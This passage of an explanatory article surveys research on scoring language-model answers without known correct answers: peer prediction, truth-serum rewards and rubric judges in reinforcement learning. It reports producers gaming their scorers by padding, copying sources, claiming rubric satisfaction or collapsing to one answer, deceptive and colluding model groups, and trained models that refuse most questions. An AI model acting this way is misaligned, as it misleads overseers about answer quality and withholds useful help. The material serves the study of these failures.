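|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| States the paper's topic | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Criticises the experiments | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

When the predictor is given the abstract, the remark about the topic scores zero because the abstract already states the topic. The criticism still scores 1.39 more than the remark.

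Lu and colleagues tested this on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered it more. Both drops were larger when the predictor was given the abstract.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues turned the method into a test for language models and restored the log *P*(*B*) term. They altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers from 2023 and measured the change in average score in standard deviations. For comparison, they had GPT-4o grade the same reviews directly.

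| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | Information score | Information score with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrases it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless fixed sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |

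Rephrasing and padding significantly raised the judge's scores but not the information scores, probably in part because the rewriting step removes much of the style and padding before scoring. The fourth row is stronger evidence, since the judge scored reviews by a model that had read only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had the whole paper, while both information scores were lower for the model's reviews. But the judge was much better at detecting missing sentences, and its scores agreed slightly better with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews (a rank correlation of 0.54, against 0.48 for the information score with the abstract).

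The choice of synopsis can change the ranking. Several language models beat the human reviewers when the predictor had read only the abstract, but the human reviewers came first when it had also read a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat these points, while people tend to leave them out. A developer therefore has to decide beforehand which remarks count as easy. Where no synopsis exists, samples of low-effort answers may serve a similar purpose. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) takes this approach for crowd work that may contain machine-written answers.

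### Supervising a large model with a small one

In January 2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, applied peer prediction to training. The method works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The algorithm picks one participant as the source, whose answer it will score, and another as the target.
3. The predictor reads the question and the source's answer, along with three earlier questions that both participants answered. The algorithm records the log-probability that the predictor gives to the target's actual answer.
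4. The algorithm repeats this without any of the source's answers and subtracts the second log-probability from the first.
5. Each participant serves as source for every other, with every predictor if there are several, and its score is the total.

To create training data, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

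The main experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only predictor was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The researchers first damaged a Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then restored most of the lost accuracy with 120,000 pairs chosen by peer prediction. Pairs chosen by a language-model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

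This shows that the score can help undo deception deliberately trained into a model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the same procedure hardly changed a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive. The researchers also fixed the pairs before training, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones the predictor overrated, as it could if trained with GRPO.

In a second set of experiments, honest and deceptive participants were copies of the same model with different instructions. The deceptive copies were told to give false but convincing answers. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of a judge model, the judge's scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap between the participants and the predictor widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

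Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant's honesty makes little difference when the juror is capable enough to work out most of the answer alone. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so a misleading answer does more damage to the prediction and gets a much lower score. The researchers found the same trend with participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

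Deception is easier to detect than mistakes, because the deceptive models here were trying to be wrong. A separate test on participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters measured the correlation between each score and whether the answer was correct.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
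| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with the small models and the judge did better with the large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, answers with higher scores were more often wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and that the overall correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy within each subject. The yes-or-no outcome can explain why the correlations are small, but not why some are negative.

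Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore does well in mathematics, where programs can already check many answers, but poorly in some of the subjects where developers most need another way to score answers.

### What the two theorems assume

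The first theorem assumes that participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Each participant privately arrives at an answer, then reports either that answer or something computed from it. If all the others are honest, no participant can raise its expected score by being dishonest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

The proof uses the fact that, when everyone is honest, a source's average score against a target equals the mutual information between their private answers. By the data processing inequality, changing an answer without learning anything new can't increase that information. But "honest" here means only that a participant reports its own answer, so a model that sincerely believes a false claim and reports it still counts as honest.

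The second theorem allows participants and predictors to have different beliefs, provided that these come independently from one population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and enough predictors. The number of each must be at least

$$16R\,\ln(R + N/\delta), \qquad \text{where } R = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon$$

*I*<sub>0</sub> limits how much one participant's answer can raise or lower the probability of another's, and *L*<sub>0</sub> limits how much two models' probabilities for the same answer can differ, both on a log scale. *N* is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that a participant can gain by dishonesty, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues' intuition is that a lie aimed at one predictor's beliefs no longer benefits the participant when the pool is large and varied.

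The theorem's guarantee requires very large groups. With *I*<sub>0</sub> and *L*<sub>0</sub> both at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,470 participants and as many predictors. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it needs about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and adding participants or predictors improved the detection of deception in the experiments. But the guarantee does not cover the training experiment, which had four participants and one predictor.

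### An equilibrium doesn't predict what training finds

Both theorems describe what happens when one participant changes its behaviour and the rest remain honest. But training changes the producer's behaviour on every prompt at once, and that behaviour may start far from the honest equilibrium or settle in a different equilibrium.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested a related reward, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each of 64 responses to a true-or-false question includes an answer and a prediction of how common "true" will be. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its predicted share, so it favours answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40 per cent answer "false" when the group predicted 25 per cent, that answer scores ln 1.6, or 0.47. The other part rewards accurate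 predictions.

After a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on questions accompanied by a user's opinion, the share of its answers that changed when the prompt included the opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent on 100 test questions. Its accuracy on prompts with the opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The training did not use the questions' correct answers.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that copying the user's opinion earns less on average in a large enough group, but they say they haven't proved where GRPO training will end up or that it will reduce copying. Two of their runs collapsed to a single answer, one using the full method and the other without the reward for accurate predictions. If most responses agree but predict more disagreement than there is, the majority answer counts as surprisingly common and earns a positive information score. Once every response gives that answer and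 predicts unanimity, all the rewards are zero and training can't move away from it.

Mytsyk and colleagues compared four related rewards, and their results also cast doubt on the theory as an explanation. Truthful answering is an equilibrium under all four, but only two reduced sycophancy. Those two both give more reward for rarer answers, which the researchers suspect is the real cause. They trained each version only once, so this remains a conjecture.

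Some dishonest strategies also score exactly as well as honesty. If every response gives the opposite of what the model believes, the answers contain as much information about one another as honest answers would. Mytsyk and colleagues reply that training is unlikely to move a model from honesty to inversion, because an instruction-trained model starts close to honesty and any mixture of honest and inverted answers scores lower than either strategy alone. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different measure of mutual information, but its proof also allows a consistent relabelling of honest answers to score the same as the honest answers themselves.

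A model rewarded only for agreement can learn to coordinate its answers regardless of the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained to match the majority of its own answers learned to answer 0 to every science problem. On one problem, it correctly calculated the mass of sugar as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives a model toward whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

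Peer prediction removes the reward for always giving the same answer. If every participant always answers 0, a predictor that has seen a few earlier answers will already expect another 0, so reading the source's answer doesn't improve its prediction. Peer prediction is less effective against a group of deceptive models that give different answers to different questions. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with a 7-billion-parameter predictor. A single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three models were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones.

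A 360-million-parameter predictor did better. It still favoured honesty with two deceptive models in the group, though its results were mixed with three. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its score. But Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem, and their theorems don't cover it.

### Errors that models share

Models can make the same mistake without coordinating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

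*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Shared errors damage peer prediction as well as voting, because one model's misconception helps to predict another's. Qiu and colleagues reply that a well-informed source can still predict a less informed target, as a good student can often guess where classmates will go wrong. This works only if the predictor can infer the common mistake from the correct answer. A small predictor may be unable to, in which case the model that repeats the mistake will score higher.

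Choosing participants whose errors differ helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors are less correlated, while repeated samples from one model repeat the same errors. The findings on correlated errors suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough, so a developer should measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

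### Shared detail that doesn't help the reader

Even when participants are honest and predictions are accurate, the score measures how much an answer reveals about other answers, not how much it helps the person who asked. Suppose only one answer to a question about a medicine mentions a rare but dangerous interaction. That warning may be the most useful sentence in the answer, but it earns little because no other answer contains it. Standard background that every answer includes could earn much more.

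Length makes this worse. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so a long shared paragraph can outweigh a short conclusion. Answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the researchers note that the reasoning dominates the score because it contains most of the words. If the predictor is shown the question, an answer no longer earns credit for restating it, but still earns credit for familiar material that the predictor wouldn't have expected from the question alone.

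Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same article or paper, and don't use word probabilities. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model identifies correctly plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it gets 85 per cent of the same-source pairs and 80 per cent of the mismatched pairs right, the score is 0.65. Random guessing gives 0, and the score can't exceed 1, however much text two responses share.

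The researchers tested the measure on translation, summarisation and peer review. In one test, it scored a pair of faithful responses higher than a pair with one faithful and one manipulated or lazy response 73 per cent of the time on average. A judge that could also see the source did so 66 per cent of the time, and chance is 50 per cent. On peer reviews, the measure managed only 54 per cent. It also held up better than the judge when the researchers added padding, repeated patterns or odd capitals to summaries, although all four alterations they tried raised its raw scores slightly.

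Some of the averages show that low-quality answers can still share a lot of information with other answers. Reviews written with minimal effort scored 0.894, nearly as high as faithful machine-written reviews at 0.901 and well above real human reviews at 0.818. News summaries with an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.623, almost the same as human-written summaries at 0.636. Most of the responses came from one model, GPT-4o-mini, which may explain why human writing shared less information with the other responses.

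Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge they didn't test the most obvious way to game their measure, which is to add as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not it helps. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the producer is adding shared material to its answer, not just altering an answer it already had. They recommend using the measure as one signal alongside expert judgement.

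Qiu and colleagues advise choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. Peer prediction therefore still needs some correct answers, though far fewer than ordinary training does. The test questions should resemble the ones the producer will face, since a predictor that works for mathematics may rank worse answers above better ones on general knowledge.

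## What producers learn when trained on the score

Training makes the answers that a scorer overrates more likely, including kinds that were rare when the developer tested the scorer. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI measured this effect for rubrics, separating two faults. The judge used in training may credit an answer with meeting criteria that it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even perfect marking can favour a worse answer.

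### The experiment

The producer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones, each with a rubric from the public RubricHub collection. In each field, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings the same. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

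Several candidate judges marked the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field, and the training judges were chosen by comparing these marks with the panel's majority vote. "False credit" below is the share of all criteria that a candidate marked met and the panel marked not met.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medical | False credit, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
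|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Size was a poor guide to how well a model judged, since GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as the model six times larger and far better than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The weaker judges mostly erred by giving too much credit, which is worse for training than giving too little because a producer can learn to exploit it.

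The panel's marks are also fallible. Measured against a separate set of about 3,200 expert marks in each field, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and fails. The strong judge scored about 80 in both fields, matching the panel members, while the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two training judges were only 4 to 6 points apart on ordinary answers, yet they had very different effects in training.

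### Credit for criteria that the answers don't meet

The researchers' main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only credit that the producer has recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they had the producer answer 300 test prompts and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every prompt. Here *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion met now but marked it not met 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members mark it not met. Otherwise each is 0.

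An invented rubric for a question about a sprained ankle shows the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, 25 steps ago | Training judge, now | Panel members marking it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to rest the ankle | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Says to apply ice for up to 20 minutes at a time | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor, and why | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
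| Says to keep the ankle raised | 2 | Met | Met | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 0.4. The credit for raising the ankle isn't counted because it isn't new, though it looks equally undeserved. The credit for ice doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepted it. If a majority could reject a credit, the rate would be 0.7, so the unanimous rule gives a cautious estimate.

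With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's, since the panel was not clearly more accurate than the strong judge when both were compared with the experts' marks.

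Training on the weak judge's scores did improve the answers at first. In medicine, the panel's score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The exploitation rate therefore probably rose partly because later training produced fewer real improvements, as well as more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These more capable models earned higher scores from the panel but exploited the judge about as much, with exploitation rates that also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

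HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as an outside test. Training with the weak judge raised the producer's score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper gives this loss as 25 per cent of the gain, but the scores it reports work out to 19 per cent. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

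A judge that is usually right can still give most new credits to answers that don't deserve them. Suppose a criterion requires two facts, and the producer usually knows only one of them. In a group of 16 answers, one gives both facts and eight give one. If the judge wrongly accepts half of those eight, five answers get the credit and four of them don't deserve it. GRPO raises the probability of all five. If the judge had accepted only one of the eight, half of the credited answers would have deserved their credit. In both cases, giving one fact is easier to learn than giving two.

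### How the judges went wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Says to take the tablet with food and avoid alcohol | "Take the tablet with food." |
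| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says the rash isn't contagious | "Your child can go to school as usual." |
| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Says the drug can damage the kidneys | "This drug can have serious side effects." |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the general difficulty of marking against rubrics. That is plausible, but the same model described every case and both judges used the same rubrics, which would also make the proportions similar.

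The judge's most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent of all cases, was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Splitting the requirement into two criteria prevents this. Where the two parts have to stay together, a developer should test the judge on answers that meet only one of them.

The third type matters most for a scorer meant to reward specific answers. In 21.1 per cent of all cases, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic. Even when a criterion names an exact fact, the producer can earn the points with a vague remark if the judge accepts anything on the same topic.

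Producers have also learned to influence judges with text that has no bearing on the question. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric training, found that some answers asserted that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. It identified these answers by searching for telltale phrases, then had Qwen3-32B mark them again with instructions not to reward such claims alone. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of that drop may come from stricter marking in general. Late in one run, all eight answers to a prompt had full marks in 41.2 per cent of groups, so the rubric score gave GRPO no basis for preferring one answer to another in those groups.

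A sudden jump in the score can be the first sign that a producer has found a weakness in the judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a blog post, describes four training runs of Qwen3-4B that used different mixtures of rewards. In one run, the share of factual-test answers that the judge marked correct stayed near 5 per cent for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95 per cent within a few hundred more. The researchers suspected an exploit because real learning would have been more gradual. The other three runs stayed flat, and the same four mixtures caused no such jump in any other model tried. If the suspicion is right, a few runs without an exploit are weak evidence that a judge is safe. Experimenters can make such failures repeatable, though, by planting a known bias in the judge.

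### When correct marking rewards worse answers

Better marking reduces undeserved credit, but the rubric itself may be incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical producer trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it marked by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

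The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges found the overall decline, but their instructions were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The decline also depended on the prompts. On HealthBench conversations, the same trained model gained 0.84 for completeness and lost 0.42 for factual correctness, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24.

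Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what each one checks. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. The last two rows below are the absence criteria.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
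|---|---|---|---|
| The answer states a particular fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| It lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| It has a suitable style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| It includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| It mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| It avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| It contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

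Although the rubrics were meant to reward specific answers, the largest gain was in safety warnings, which a producer can attach to almost any medical answer. Criteria that check for particular facts carry half the weight and are the reason for writing a rubric for each prompt, but the share of them that answers met rose by less than 13 points.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might be false, bloated or irrelevant. Even HealthBench, for which physicians wrote explicit penalties, puts 76.1 per cent of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5 per cent on absence criteria.

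### More claims and more false claims

During this run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. To see whether presence criteria were connected with this, the researchers compared each answer with the average for its own prompt across eight stages of training. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden any tendency for errors and criteria met to rise together, because hard questions tend to have more errors and fewer criteria met. The table gives correlations on a scale from −1 to 1.

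| | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no connection to the number of criteria met. An answer can contain more errors simply because it makes more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two false ones on average, and an answer with 50 contains five. The rubrics gave little weight to penalties for these errors, so a producer could still raise its score by adding guesses.

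This evidence is correlational, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of field and judge only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They say that reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones would test the explanation.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives firmer evidence that a check for presence can teach padding. A producer explained decisions, and the researchers could calculate the true quality of each explanation. When they trained the producer on that exact score, its results on new cases rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. They also trained it on a check that tested only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision. This check couldn't detect unnecessary features, and late in training one explanation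 cited eight where three were enough. The explanations were of ordinary length, so a length penalty would probably have missed the problem.

### Easy points in place of the important decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine, this time with three runs of each main method. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub rubrics raised its HealthBench score for coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score for appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The coverage criteria were written for each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The appropriateness criteria were separate ones that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

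The trained model's answers were about four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in the text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising anyone to call an ambulance.

The paper attributes the problem to the way most rubric scorers combine marks. In a weighted sum, a producer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting several easier criteria. To see what such a sum rewards, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the score changed.

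| Edit | Average change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing an answer shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Compared with that baseline, removing the most important advice or adding a risky test barely affected the score. Naming a specific item raised it substantially, even when the answer said nothing useful about the item. The scorer rated specific answers above generic ones, as its designers would have wanted, but an answer could earn the higher score just by including a name.

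The researchers then changed how the scorer combined the marks but kept the wording of every criterion. In one version, they grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in the group. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

| Scoring during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
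| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference to appropriateness. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using an overall mark recovered slightly more. Summing the criteria therefore did contribute to the loss, but the paper's claim that the medical criteria are not to blame goes too far, since every rubric-trained version in the table remained at least 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers explain that the needless test lost no points because no criterion prohibited it, which is the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The original model's 54.1 also somewhat overstates its quality, since cautious answers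 helped it on the physicians' criteria while it failed most of the others.

The reversal didn't happen in every field. Training on a weighted sum lowered the researchers' measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. They couldn't explain the gain. Medicine's loss was probably large partly because many of its criteria require the answer to mention something, so a bare name can satisfy them. Science criteria more often require a derivation or a calculation, which a producer can't replace with a name, though it can still add correct material that nobody asked for.

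Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, also compared the answers without a rubric. In medicine, they picked the untrained model's answers in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs respectively. In dialogue and writing, both picked the trained model's answers more often. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model's answers in about 1 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in about 90 per cent. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't reveal a single true ranking, and the conclusion of a developer who relies on one judge for this check could depend on which judge they use.

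### Copying in place of answering

Producers that answer from documents can also appear specific by copying sentences from them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and the producer writes an answer from them. A common score is the share of the answer's sentences that the passages support, according to a checking model. A copied sentence is almost certain to pass and contains exact names and dates on the right subject, but it may not answer the question.

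Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this score favours copying. Write ρ for the share of sentences that the producer copies, *s*<sub>c</sub> for the share of copied sentences that pass, and *s*<sub>a</sub> for the share of its own sentences that pass. The score is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset marked by people, 12.2 per cent of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported by the sources, compared with 1.9 per cent of those they copied. At these rates, a model that copies 40 per cent of its sentences scores 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103, or 0.92. If it copies 80 per cent, it scores 0.96, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

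Qwen3.5-9B was trained on this score and tested on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. A word counted as copied if it was part of a run of at least five words taken from a passage. A sentence counted as empty if the question alone supported it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column below shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the text.

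| Training | Average length (words) | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences | Score | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 87.1 | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 98.9 | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 92.3 | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 92.0 | 20.2% |

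Ordinary GRPO brought the score close to 100, while the informativeness of the answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6 per cent. Copying doesn't explain the whole fall, because a 14-word answer also has little room for several expected answers. Copying raised the score by making each sentence safer, and shortening raised it by leaving out sentences that might fail.

The penalties mostly replaced one problem with another. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level but more than doubled the share of questions the model refused to answer. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused 64.5 per cent of questions and scored worst of all on the expected answers. Smaller Llama models refused much less under the copying penalty, but under the KL penalty they copied more than before training.

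GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated its effect on answers from untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5 per cent of the properly supported sentences the model had written itself, 72.0 per cent of the copied ones and 58.8 per cent of the empty ones. Scoring each sentence separately didn't stop the copying, because a copied sentence still earned full credit. To reduce copying without causing another problem, the researchers also had to give no credit to copied or empty sentences. Even then, the trained models became less willing to refuse when the passages didn't contain the answer.

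### What a better judge changes

In Mahmoud and colleagues' paired runs, using a stronger judge in training reduced the loss of quality. Judges without a rubric rated the medical producer's overall quality 2.26 points out of 7 lower than the original model's after training with the weak judge, and 0.95 lower with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge therefore removed more than half of the damage in medicine and about four-fifths in science, which made it worth using. But even in science, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained producer's answers only 37.6 per cent of the time.

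A judge's errors do more harm when they affect a whole kind of question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and the error didn't spread to others. Errors about a whole kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its marks refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions about such capitals. The loss didn't show in the overall accuracy and abstention rates. Developers should therefore examine a judge's errors by type of question and type of criterion, and treat a cluster of similar errors as more dangerous than the same number scattered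 at random.

Yue and Vance also found that a much stronger judge, or even the answer key, added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. In this setting at least, a better judge helped mainly because the producer didn't learn the judge's blind spots, and the producer gained very little knowledge from it.

A better judge can correct undeserved credit for half-met requirements, loose matches and answers that merely claim to be right, but it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing even when marked accurately. The passages did support the copied sentences, and copying had the same advantage when people did the checking. A safety warning that meets its criterion earns its points even if the reader didn't need it, and no judge can deduct points for a false claim that the rubric gives it no reason to check.

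A developer can tell which problem is present by having a stronger judge mark the producer's answers with the same rubric. If the score drops sharply, the problem is the training judge. If the score holds but people who haven't seen the rubric prefer the producer's earlier answers, the developer has to change the criteria or the way the scorer combines them.

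## Measuring usefulness apart from the score

Marking the answers again with a stronger judge is only one way to check a rising score. Some checks are quick enough to repeat every few training steps. Others need experts or members of the public and take weeks, but they come closer to measuring usefulness. The measures below are listed roughly from quickest to slowest.

### The producer's own probabilities

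Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. It compares how the producer writes when it receives only the prompt, as in training, with how it writes when its instructions also contain the rubric. At regular points in a run, the producer writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each of those answers is with the rubric and without it. The average difference is the self-internalization gap:

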